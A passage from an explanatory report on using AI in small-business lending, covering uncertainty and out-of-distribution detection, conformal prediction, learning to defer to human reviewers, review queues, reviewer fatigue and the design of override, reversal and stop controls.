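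Disagreement among several models helps to separate the two. Suppose the lender trains five models on the same past loans, each from a different random starting point. All five give the shop a 50% chance of default. They give the founder 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which also averages 50%. If p is one model's prediction and p̄ the average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is 0.25 for both applicants. For the shop, all 0.25 comes from the average of p(1 − p), which measures ambiguity. For the founder, 0.08 comes from the variance, which measures disagreement. Researchers call ambiguity in the outcome *aleatoric* uncertainty, and they call uncertainty that more data could reduce *epistemic* uncertainty. Lending to more young founders would bring the five models' predictions closer together. The prediction for the shop would stay at 50% even after more loans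 to such shops, so the officer would need a new kind of evidence, such as a telephone call.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Suppose a simple credit model puts the odds of default at 1 to 16 for an applicant with no late payments and doubles them for each late payment. No borrower in the training data had more than six late payments, for which the model gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A new applicant has 14, all because her bank set up a standing order wrongly. The model keeps doubling and gives odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. Its confidence is higher because she is so far from the training data. Training five such models might not help detect that she is unusual, because they could all have learned the same doubling.

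A classifier also has to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on. When Park and colleagues gave photographs of faces to a model that classifies seven types of skin lesion, it labelled every face a vascular lesion.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the best-known comparison of methods for estimating a model's confidence under distribution shift. They trained neural networks on images, text and online advertising data, then tested them on increasingly altered versions of that data. The photographs, for example, had 16 types of distortion at five levels of intensity. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew.

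One common method adjusts a model's probabilities on held-out data so that, for instance, answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The adjustment worked well on data like the training data but much less well on data that differed strongly from it. On the advertising data, it made predictions for shifted inputs worse than no adjustment. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks did best on most tests, and using five gave most of the benefit.

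Later measurements on medical data show that a network's confidence can fail badly at detecting unusual inputs. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) took records of intensive-care patients and multiplied one measurement by 10, 100 or 1,000, much as a misplaced decimal point would. As the error grew, the AUROC for detecting the altered records rose from 74% to 89% and then 91% with the Mahalanobis distance in one type of network, but fell from 49% to 35% and then 17% with the same network's confidence. At 17%, the network was usually more confident about the altered records than about the real ones. Confidence worked better in the transformer, a newer type of network, with an AUROC of 71% at the largest error.

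Recent models for tabular data can be more confident about a new type of case than about a known type from a new person. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied models such as TabPFN, which reads a table of labelled examples along with each new case and predicts without further training. On gesture data, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for people already in the table, 51% for new people making the same types of gesture, and 76% for a type of gesture that wasn't in the table. A flag for low confidence would therefore have picked out the new people and missed the new gesture.

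This matters to a lender because most applicants are new to it. Wu and colleagues address the problem by leaving whole groups of people or sellers out of the table, scoring them against the rest, and using the results to learn how routine newcomers score. A lender could do the same with whole businesses or months when it sets its threshold. Ordinary random splits overstated the performance of all eight detectors that Wu and colleagues compared on six tasks, by 5 to 16 points of AUROC.

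### Conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose the lender has 999 past loans that the AI didn't train on. The lender scores each loan as 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to what happened, so surprising outcomes score high. For a 90% guarantee, the lender uses the 900th lowest score as the cutoff. If that is 0.7, the set for a new applicant contains every outcome that the AI rates at least 30% likely. A bakery with an 8% risk of default gets the set "repays". A shop with a 45% risk gets "repays or defaults", and the lender can flag any applicant whose set has two answers.

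The same ranking works with any detector's scores. If 19 of 999 routine applications score at least as high as the new one, its *conformal p-value* is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 2%. Flagging every application with a p-value of 5% or less keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 5%, whatever the distribution of scores.

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. The guarantee for prediction sets also holds only on average. If 5% of cases are unusual, the sets could include the right answer for 94% of routine cases and 14% of unusual ones and reach 90% overall. The applicant with 14 late payments would get a set with one answer, because the AI's confidence is so high.

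*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* notes this problem for tissue slides that differ from the training data, so its system adds a separate detector for them. The detector had an AUROC of 96%. At a threshold where 90% of its flags were correct, it caught 92% of the unusual slides. A smaller share of its flags would be correct in a hospital where such slides are rarer than in the test.

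### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unusual cases would miss many of the AI's errors. In the first section's invented example, the AI gets 90 of 900 routine applications wrong and 50 of 100 unusual ones. Flagging every unusual application would catch 50 of the 140 errors, and the AI would have been right about half of the flagged applications.

An unfamiliar input does no harm if the pattern the AI learned still holds. When a lender opens a branch in a new town, every applicant has an unfamiliar postcode, but they may repay just as its other customers do. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) try to detect only changes that could worsen a model's predictions. They train additional models to match the original on old cases while disagreeing with it as much as possible on a batch of new ones. The training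 gives more weight to matching the original on one more old case than to disagreeing with it on the entire batch, so the models disagree only where they can still match it on the old cases.

Suppose these models can reverse eight of ten decisions in the new town, but only two of ten for a comparable batch of earlier applicants. The training data then provide little guidance about the new town, and the lender should be cautious there. If the models can reverse only two in both batches, the unfamiliar postcodes probably don't matter. The test can work with as few as ten cases, but it evaluates the batch as a whole, so it can't show which applicant needs attention.

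To catch more of the AI's errors, a flag should also respond to familiar cases that are hard. *Selective classification* allows a model to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends this to withholding answers on both unfamiliar cases and hard familiar ones, by combining a score for each. A simple version estimates the chance that the AI is wrong as

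(1 − u)(1 − c) + u·e,

where u is the probability that the case is unfamiliar, c is the AI's confidence and e is its error rate on unfamiliar cases. The table uses invented figures, with e at 40%.

| Application | Probability that it is unfamiliar | AI's confidence | Estimated chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Shop with a mixed record | 1% | 55% | 45% |
| Founder aged 22 | 90% | 97% | 36% |

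A threshold of 20% flags both the shop, which distance alone would have missed, and the founder, whom confidence alone would have missed. But the lender has to estimate u and e, which is hard when it has seen few unusual cases.

A combined score also doesn't show why a case was flagged. The method in *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) can separate the reasons by rejecting a case as either unfamiliar or ambiguous. This would help the officer, who should distrust the AI's confidence about the founder but look for more evidence about the shop.

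In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if two scores pass separate thresholds, one for how familiar the input looks and one for how confident the model is. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of routine images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Adding the best second score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the unusual images were very different from these photographs, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were more similar.

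Even these gains are optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the test images. In a stricter test, they chose the thresholds using one kind of unusual image (other photographs) and tested them on another (handwritten digits). Two scores reached an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone. The best possible thresholds would have reached 31.9. A lender that tunes its flags on applications from young founders may similarly find that the flags work less well on applications from beekeepers.

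Another approach is to set the threshold from known errors. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) compare a model's probabilities for a case with its average probabilities for cases where it correctly gave the same answer. They send the case to a person if the distance between the two is at least as large as the smallest distance among known errors. This catches every known error, but would miss a future error with a smaller distance. They tested the method only on standard sets of digits and photographs, so their results don't show how it would handle inputs from outside those sets.

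### Current detection rates

How well detectors work depends mostly on how much the unusual cases differ from the training data. *Far* out-of-distribution cases come from a clearly different source, such as a leg X-ray sent to a model for chest X-rays, while *near* ones closely resemble the training data. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used patients from a different intensive-care dataset as the unusual cases, several detectors had an AUROC above 95%. When they built the detectors on patients over 70 and used younger patients from the same dataset as the unusual cases, no detector did much better than chance.

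The second result is less alarming than it looks, because 68-year-old and 72-year-old patients have much in common, and the model's predictions may be equally good for both. If the file records age and the hospital knows that age matters, the hospital can also check age directly.

Near cases are sometimes easy to detect. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* tested detectors on two sets of slides, one of a lymphoma and one of lymph nodes with and without metastases from another cancer. The detectors use *autoencoders*, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs and tend to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. These detectors separated the two sets almost perfectly, while some other models had an AUROC of about 60%. The two sets came from different collections, so the autoencoders may have detected differences in how laboratories prepared the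 slides as well as differences in disease.

Two image studies from 2026 give figures for near and far cases. *AOE* (2026) includes plain confidence as a baseline. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained to match images with text. The table lists their figures alongside those of Wu and colleagues, who counted a case as unusual if the model had no examples of its class. It also includes *FPR95*, the share of one kind of case that a method gets wrong when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other kind right. A lower FPR95 is better.

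| Source | Detector | Unusual cases | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 14 tables | Confidence | Unknown classes | 56.6 | 68.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, 14 tables | Nearest neighbours | Unknown classes | 74.2 | 59.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, 14 tables | Their combined method | Unknown classes | 81.8 | 50.3 |
| *AOE*, CIFAR-100 | Confidence | Near | 80.3 | 54.8 |
| *AOE*, CIFAR-100 | Confidence | Far | 77.8 | 58.7 |
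| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Image–text matching | Near (other objects) | 84.2 | 60.9 |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | Image–text matching | Far (textures) | 96.7 | 18.2 |

In CIFAR-100, confidence was slightly worse at detecting far images than near ones, which fits the earlier finding that a model can be confident about inputs unlike anything it has seen. The image–text detector did much better on far images.

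The tables are the closest of these tests to a lender's data, and even the best detector there had an FPR95 of about 50%. The lender in the earlier break-even example had 50 unusual cases in 1,000 and needed at least 40% of flags to be correct. Studies differ in whether they hold routine or unusual cases at 95%, but the detector would fall short either way. A threshold that accepts 95% of routine cases would catch about 25 unusual ones and raise about 48 false alarms, so about a third of the flags would be correct. A threshold that catches 95% of unusual cases would flag about 48 of them along with about 478 routine ones.

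Language models can help detect unusual inputs to an image classifier. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text, to help decide whether an image belongs to any known category. In tests with 300 and 500 categories, it improved FPR95 by less than one percentage point. FPR95 is the share of images from outside the known categories that are wrongly accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of images from the known categories.

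A method that detects unusual inputs may not detect questions that are unfamiliar to the language model itself. A lender that uses a language model to read applications usually can't measure how far they are from the model's training text, because the lender doesn't have that text. It could ask the model how confident it is, or compare the answers of several models. But a model can report high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and several models can give the same wrong answer, so the lender would have to test these signals on its own unusual applications before relying on them.

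### Facts that never reach the detector

None of these detectors can respond to a fact that nobody has entered. As the first section explained, the builder whose customer has paid gets the same score as a builder who has an identical file but hasn't been paid. Across many such pairs, a detector's AUROC for identifying the builders who have been paid is exactly 50%, however much data or computing power it uses.

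The builder may still be flagged for another reason. If his late payments put the AI's estimate of default near 50%, a method that flags ambiguous cases will catch his, and the officer may call him and learn about the settled debt. If his record is so poor that the AI's estimate is 95%, the method will not flag him, even though the same fact is missing.

The café beside the closing factory has the same problem until someone records the closure. A lender can reduce the problem by collecting more information, for example by asking every applicant whether a major customer has recently paid, left or closed. The software can then use the answers as inputs. But the lender has to think of each question in advance and can't include every rare event that might matter on a form.

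## Dividing cases between the AI and human reviewers

A detector can show that an application is unusual, but a lender that uses deferral still has to decide which applications to hand to an officer. If a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad, the lender should hand over an application with file x when

P(officer is right | x) − P(AI is right | x) > c/V,

where c is the cost of a review and V the cost of a wrong decision. The break-even rule for flags makes the same comparison on average, over all flagged cases. With reviews at $20 and wrong decisions at $1,000, the officer has to be more than two percentage points better. The figures in the table are invented.

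| Application | AI's chance of being right | Officer's chance of being right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 95% | 85% | AI |
| Shop with a mixed record | 55% | 56% | AI |
| Builder with one large late payment | 70% | 82% | Officer |

The AI's confidence is lowest for the shop, but the officer can hardly do better, so a review would waste her time. Deferring whenever the AI's confidence is low is therefore often worse than deferring only when a review is likely to be worth the reviewer's time.

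The rule depends only on the file, so it treats two builders with identical files alike. It can still use officers' private information. If officers have done well on past applications like the builder's because they telephoned the applicants, the system can send them every such file, even though the file doesn't contain what the next builder will tell them.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

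*Learning to defer* is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate these chances from past cases. Madras and colleagues (2018) showed that a system that accounts for the expert's strengths and biases can be more accurate and fairer than one that only withholds doubtful answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) found a sound way to train the model and the deferral rule together. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the method.

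The aim is to minimise the errors of whoever decides each case, which means minimising the average of

(1 − r) · 1[h ≠ y] + r · 1[m ≠ y].

Here h is the model's answer, m the person's answer and y the truth. The value of r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket counts 1 for an error. Software can't minimise this count by small adjustments, because most small adjustments change no answers and so give no hint of which direction is better. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The lender's model would divide its probability among "repays", "defaults" and "defer", and training would minimise

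−log p(y) − 1[m = y] · log p(defer).

This loss falls when the model puts more probability on the outcome that occurred. In cases the person got right, the loss also falls when the model puts more probability on "defer".

Suppose that many applicants have identical files, 70% of them repay, and the officer is right about 80% of them. The average loss is then

−0.7 log p(repays) − 0.3 log p(defaults) − 0.8 log p(defer).

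It is lowest when the three probabilities are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, which makes them 39%, 17% and 44%. The system defers because "defer" has the highest probability. This happens whenever the officer is more likely to be right than the best single answer, here 80% against 70%. Dividing p(defer) by 1 − p(defer) gives the officer's accuracy of 80%, so the lender can subtract the cost of a review before comparing it with the 70%. Real models may estimate these figures badly, and several later papers try to correct that.

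For each past case, the training data must contain the file, the outcome and the person's own decision. If the officer saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, her recorded decision partly reflects it. The small-business lender has suitable decisions, though old ones, from 2016 to 2020, when its experts worked without an AI. It also doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

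Gao and colleagues developed a method for such incomplete records. It weights each past decision by one divided by the estimated probability that people would make that decision in a case with the same file. If officers approved half of the applicants with a certain kind of file, each approved loan counts twice, once for itself and once for a refused applicant. The method works only if the approved and refused applicants don't differ in any relevant way that the file leaves out.

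An officer who telephones applicants breaks that condition. Suppose 100 builders have identical poor files. Fifty of them have since collected their late payments, and 90% of those will repay a loan. Only 30% of the other 50 will. The officer calls all 100 and approves the 50 who have collected, of whom 45 repay and five default. If a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $5,000, the lender makes $20,000.

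The weighted record suggests that approving all 100 applications would bring 90 repayments and a profit of $40,000, so the system approves them all without sending them to the officer. In fact 60 repay and 40 default, and the lender loses $140,000. The estimate was too high because it included the benefit of what the officer learned by telephone, which the AI does not have. Gao and colleagues state the assumption and mention alternatives for when it fails, but private information is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

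The records also contain no evidence about choices officers have never made. If they never lent to founders under 25, no weighting can show how such loans would have turned out. One extension of the method assumes that an option nobody chose would have been worse. That is reasonable for content that moderators always remove because the law is clear, but it could turn a habit of not lending to young founders into a permanent rule.

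Gao and colleagues can train the AI first and the deferral rule afterwards, or train both together. Training them together lets the AI specialise. A simple model has to give low winter income the same weight for all businesses, even if it is a bad sign for a shop and means nothing for a beekeeper. If officers assess the beekeepers, the model only has to fit the shops. But it then gets worse at assessing beekeepers, so it can't stand in when no officer is available.

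### A router that has seen few unusual cases

The *router*, the part of the system that decides who gets each case, learns from the same mostly routine records as the AI. Suppose the officer was right about 16 of the lender's 20 past beekeepers and the AI about 14. Her advantage is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 14 if their errors are independent, so 20 cases are too few for the router to learn who is better. It has no past cases like the 22-year-old founder's, so it must extrapolate. The problem is worse for the applicant whose 14 late payments were caused by a faulty standing order. The AI puts her risk of default at 99.9%, so a router that relies on this figure will leave the case with the AI.

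Gao and colleagues recognise this problem and add a separate detector that learns only what the training inputs look like. Any case unlike those inputs goes to a person, whatever the router estimates. This method has the advantage of assuming nothing about how new cases differ from old ones.

The policy assumes that people handle unusual cases better than the AI. Gao and colleagues argue that human reasoning adapts to new situations, and cite a study in which people did better than an algorithm at pricing quotes with unique characteristics. Liu and colleagues, however, found that even on unusual cases, people were at best about one point more accurate than the AI. With a two-point penalty for each review, the policy would have failed on all three of their tasks.

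However, those participants had only the facts that the model had. A loan officer can ask the young founder for his order book or find out why 14 payments were late. Sending unusual cases to people makes much more sense when they can obtain new information than when they can only reread the file.

A lender can also measure the officers' advantage over the AI. For each flagged case sent to an officer, the software can record what the AI would have decided, without showing it to the officer. If officers are right on 75% of unusual cases and the AI on 60%, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, the difference would equal two standard errors after about 76 cases with known outcomes. The lender may find that officers do better than the AI on some kinds of flagged case but not on others, such as applicants whose only unusual feature is a new postcode.

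### Marking in advance where the AI may act

A lender can also start from the opposite default and let the AI decide only the kinds of case that people have approved. Lai and colleagues call this *conditional delegation*. Before the AI goes into use, people specify the cases where they trust it, and all others go to manual review or another model. The lender might let the AI decide applications for less than $30,000 from bakeries with at least three years of accounts. A commercial beekeeper's application would then go to a loan officer, even if nobody had thought about beekeepers.

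In the experiment on toxic comments described earlier, the model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half the participants wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments, and half wrote rules for Reddit comments, on which the model performed much worse. Most participants could search for a word and see which comments containing it the model classified as toxic. If they trusted the model on those comments, they added the word to their list. The system then reported a comment only if it contained a listed word and the model predicted that it was toxic. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, like those Reddit moderators already use, which report every comment containing a listed word.

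Lai and colleagues mainly measured precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. Delegation improved the model's performance on both sites but beat the keyword rules only on Wikipedia, where people and the model complemented each other. For example, a rule that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless, but the Wikipedia model was good at telling when "you" was part of an insult, so a person could safely let it act on those comments.

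On Reddit, the model's precision was only 58% even when it reported only comments with a probability of at least 93%, so it reported about two harmless comments for every three toxic ones. Individual delegation rules were no more precise there than individual keyword rules. Some participants also saw a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often, and their rules, taken together, were significantly less precise than the keyword rules. Only six of those words identified comments on which the model did better than usual. The list helped participants write rules faster, but they seem to have copied words from it without checking how the model performed.

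People can therefore identify where a good model is reliable, but setting careful boundaries won't make up for a bad model. The participants were crowd workers who spent about ten minutes on the task and wrote about ten rules each, so experienced moderators might do better. The two sites also differ in ways other than their similarity to the training data. For example, swearing may more often be friendly on Reddit.

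In this experiment, comments outside the rules received no action, but a lender would need an officer to review every loan application outside the AI's region. The builder and the café by the closing factory might also fall inside the region, because their files look ordinary. With conditional delegation, though, an officer who hears about the factory can remove that street from the AI's region the same day, long before there are any defaults from which to retrain the AI.

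### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

The best direct test of dividing cases comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked online participants, who could search the web, to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers had adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

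In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability x. The researchers used these judgments to estimate V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing x. (This V is unrelated to the cost of a wrong decision.) An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the cases where this probability exceeds V(x) and send the rest to people.

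When x was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when x was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to automate those cases and give people the uncertain ones in between, about 45% of the total. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tested this policy and four others.

| Who decides | What people see about each statement | Correct (%) |
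|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3 |
| People decide everything | No AI assessment | 68.9 |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 72.3 |
| People decide everything | One of three levels of probability | 72.5 |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No individual AI assessment | 74.7 |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9 |

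Dividing the cases did better than either the AI alone or people with the AI's help. It also cut the human time per statement, averaged over all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20. But once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. A probability near 50% gives a person little information, and where the probability is more informative, the AI does better alone.

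The results also show a weakness in training a router on decisions that people made without the AI. From such decisions, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that people would be right on 61% of the statements that the AI rated as probably false. People who saw the AI's assessment of those statements were right on 73%. This is another reason to measure people's accuracy under their actual working conditions.

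The August 2026 revision of the study estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With web access, Sol alone is right on 86.4% of statements. The best division of cases still sends 13.9% of them to people, but it improves accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer for every 35 reviews, compared with one for every 20 with GPT-4o. Letting people decide every case with Sol's help would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. These are predictions based on the 2024 participants' behaviour, and people might respond differently to a better AI. The share of real errors that people could fix is also uncertain, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

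The experiment involved uncertain cases, which are not necessarily unusual. All the statements came from one collection, and the policy works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. A lender that copied the policy would automatically reject the applicant with 14 late payments, because the AI is so confident about her, and no officer would see her file. Selective automation is therefore riskier than ordinary assistance for cases like hers, unless a detector that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence keeps them from being automated.

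### Whether reviewers should see the AI's answer

When a lender sends a case to a human reviewer, it can show the reviewer the AI's answer or withhold it. This choice made almost no difference in the fact-checking experiment. Withholding the answer may still be safer for flagged cases, because misleading predictions harmed nurses' performance so much in the experiment by Morey and colleagues. The fact-checking results can't confirm this, because the AI in that experiment gave calibrated probabilities.

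The radiology study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases. The later fact-checking paper compares the two groups with a formula for how people combine evidence:

log-odds of the final judgment = b · (AI's log-odds) + c · (log-odds from the person's own evidence).

If the two pieces of evidence are independent and the starting odds are even, b (the weight on the AI's prediction) and c (the weight on the person's own evidence) should both be 1. For the radiologists, b was 0.26 and c was 0.87. For the fact-checkers, they were 0.8 and 1.6. If the AI puts the probability of a disease at 90% and a person's own evidence points to 25%, the right combined answer is 75%. Someone with the radiologists' weights would arrive at about 40%, and someone with the fact-checkers' weights at 50%.

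To explain the difference in weights, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust outside advice but don't know their own abilities. The tasks also differed, so this is only a hypothesis. More notably, both studies support giving most cases to either the AI or a person, even though the people in them made different mistakes. The two research teams overlap, so an independent replication would be valuable.

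Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose what to disclose. Agarwal and colleagues mention an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people put in so much less effort with a precise AI that a less precise one led to better results. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) designed a recommendation algorithm to perform as well as possible in the worst case, using a framework that compares what would happen under different recommendations. On this view, a recommendation's accuracy matters less than its effect on decisions. If showing "reject" would correct three officers' decisions and make five others wrong, the lender should not show it.

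### Choosing which flagged cases to review

The lender may not have enough officers to review every flagged application. In the earlier example, the flag went off on 100 of 1,000 applications, of which 40 were unusual and 60 were false alarms. The officer was 15 points better than the AI on unusual cases and 10 points worse on routine ones, so reviewing all 100 gained nothing overall. If she has time for only 50 and takes them in order of arrival, she can expect to gain nothing from those either.

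She can do better if the detector's score helps to separate the real cases from the false alarms. If a flagged case has probability u of being unusual, her expected advantage in percentage points is

15u − 10(1 − u) = 25u − 10.

The next table divides the 100 flagged applications into four groups by score, with invented numbers.

| Flagged applications | Unusual | Routine | Change in correct decisions if the officer decides |
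|---|---|---|---|
| 25 highest scores | 20 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Next 25 | 12 | 13 | +0.5 |
| Next 25 | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| 25 lowest scores | 2 | 23 | −2.0 |

Reviewing the top 50 cases gains three correct decisions, but having a second officer review the other 50 would lose all three. If each review costs $20 and each wrong decision costs $1,000, reviewing the second 25 cases costs $500 and saves $500. The lender could therefore stop after 25 and be no worse off, even if the officer has time for more.

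The ranking should reflect expected gain, which depends only partly on how strange a case looks. The strangest application of the month may be one that nobody can judge. The size of the loan and the time a review takes also matter. Suppose one review takes ten minutes and has a 10-point advantage on a decision worth $1,000, for an expected gain of $100. Another takes an hour and has a 4-point advantage on a decision worth $10,000, for an expected gain of $400. The longer review gains more in total, but an officer who is short of time gains $600 an hour from reviews of the first kind and $400 an hour from the second.

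### Queues

A ranking works when the lender can collect the day's flagged cases and choose among them. If it must decide about each one on arrival, it also has to consider the cases already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can send them to a limited pool of experts. The system judges its confidence in an answer by, for example, how many of several generated answers agree. It defers when the model's accuracy at that level of confidence is below

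1 − M/E,

where E is the cost of a wrong answer and M the full cost of adding a case to the queue. M includes the review itself and the extra waiting that the case will cause.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $1,000, a review $20, and each period of waiting $10 per case, and that the experts finish one case every two periods on average. For the last question of the day, with b cases already in the queue, the formulas give

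M = 20 + 10 · [(b + 1)/0.5 − 1].

With an empty queue, M is $30, so the system should defer unless the model is at least 97% accurate. With nine cases waiting, M is $210 and the threshold falls to 79%. The threshold can be lower still earlier in the day, because the new case may also delay cases that arrive later.

The system has to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence, but it can only use answers that an expert has reviewed. If the first three reviewed answers at some level are all correct, a simple estimate of 100% would stop all further reviews at that level, and later mistakes would never be found. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues avoids this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy. Over 50,000 questions, the bound is about 1% after three correct answers out of three, and 88% after 100 out of 100. The model would need more than 430 correct answers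 in a row to pass the 97% threshold. On a set of medical questions, taking the review queue into account greatly reduced costs when the experts couldn't keep up, and made no difference when they could.

These results are less reassuring for unusual cases, because the experts in the model are always right and the relation between confidence and accuracy never changes. A lender also can't collect hundreds of reviews of a kind of case that appears twice a year. Lowering the threshold as the queue grows is risky too. When the factory closes, many applications from the neighbourhood become unusual at once. The officers' queue fills, and the system lets the AI decide more cases just when it has become less reliable. The model by Saketos and colleagues allows only deferring a case or accepting the AI's answer, but a lender can also postpone some decisions until an officer is free.

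### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

The officer's accuracy may also change during the day. Suppose tiredness has lowered it by 10 points on both kinds of case by late afternoon. Her advantage on unusual cases shrinks from 15 points to 5, and her disadvantage on routine ones grows from 10 to 20. A flagged case is now worth handing over only if it is more than 80% likely to be unusual, up from 40%. If she reviews the 50 highest-scoring applications when tired, the lender loses two correct decisions instead of gaining three.

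Changes of this size do occur. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their own method makes the deferral rule depend on time. One version learns a separate rule for each point in a session, and another uses a network that also takes in whether the person was right on the most recent deferred case with a known result.

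The researchers tested both methods on simulated experts. For photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. The new methods raised the system's accuracy most for one annotator, from 90.4% to about 94%, and least for another, from 93.9% to 94.9%. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, but there were only 200 answers from each annotator, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for a general group of patients. The gain in a hospital would probably be smaller, because the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

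Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. The network lost at most 0.36 points on the photographs when it had no feedback on whether the person had been right. This helps a lender, which may wait months to learn whether today's decisions were right. The lender could get much of the benefit by scheduling the hardest reviews for the hours when officers have done best in the past.

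Feedback mattered more when the person departed from her usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on the cases it sends her. If it classifies her as tired and stops sending them, it can't detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check. The accuracy of their simulated experts depended only on the time, but tiredness may do more damage on difficult cases. For example, at five o'clock an officer may still handle bakeries as well as ever but have stopped telephoning builders.

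## Designing the override control, its limits and its records

A system can send the right application to the right loan officer and still give her no good way to correct the AI. If her screen offers only "accept" and "reject", she can't give the builder a smaller loan. If the AI has already emailed him a refusal, she can apologise but she can't prevent it. Designers can give her four kinds of control:

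- *Approval*: the AI proposes an action and waits until she agrees.
- *Adjustment*: she changes a value, such as the amount or the interest rate, and keeps the rest of the recommendation.
- *Reversal*: the AI acts, and she can undo the result afterwards.
- *Stopping*: she halts the system, so that it takes no further action on any case.

Adjustment suits decisions about quantities, where the AI may be roughly right. The choice among the other three depends mainly on how quickly the decision must be made and whether anyone can undo the result.

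| | Reversible result | Irreversible result |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a review | Reversal, or approval if mistakes are expensive to undo | Approval |
| No time for a review | Reversal | Limits set in advance, and a way to stop the system |

A loan payment suits human approval before it is sent, because the money is hard to get back and the borrower can wait an hour for it. A bank has to block a suspicious card payment within seconds, but a reviewer can lift the block later. An instant transfer is too fast to review and can't be reversed, so the bank can only set a maximum amount beforehand and stop all transfers if something looks wrong.

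Approval is often the most expensive control because somebody pays for it on every case. Suppose an AI changes customers' credit limits, 2% of its changes are wrong, and a wrong change costs the lender $5,000 if nobody corrects it. Without any control, errors cost an average of $100 per change. If an officer approves each change, at $20 a review, and catches 60% of the errors, the average cost falls to $60. If the lender instead lets the changes go through, finds 70% of the errors in time and puts each of those right for $100, the average is about $31. When nothing can be undone, reversal is worthless and approval is better than no control whenever

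p·a·V > c,

where p is the share of actions that are wrong, a the share of errors the reviewer catches, V the cost of an error and c the cost of a review.

Somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. A customer will complain if the AI wrongly cuts their credit limit, but probably won't if it raises the limit too far. The lender would need its own checks to find limits that were raised too far.

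Stopping the system is for faults that affect many cases at once, such as Equifax's coding error. Correcting hundreds of thousands of scores one at a time would be impractical, so a lender that noticed the fault early would do better to stop using the scores. It would then need another way to decide applications, such as using an older model or having officers review a smaller number of them. A lender that hasn't planned for this may keep a faulty system running because it has no workable alternative.

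### Limits on adjustment

If officers can change the AI's figures, they will change many that were already good. One answer is to cap the size of each change. The best-known evidence for caps comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which studied how to make people more willing to use imperfect algorithms that still predict better than they do.

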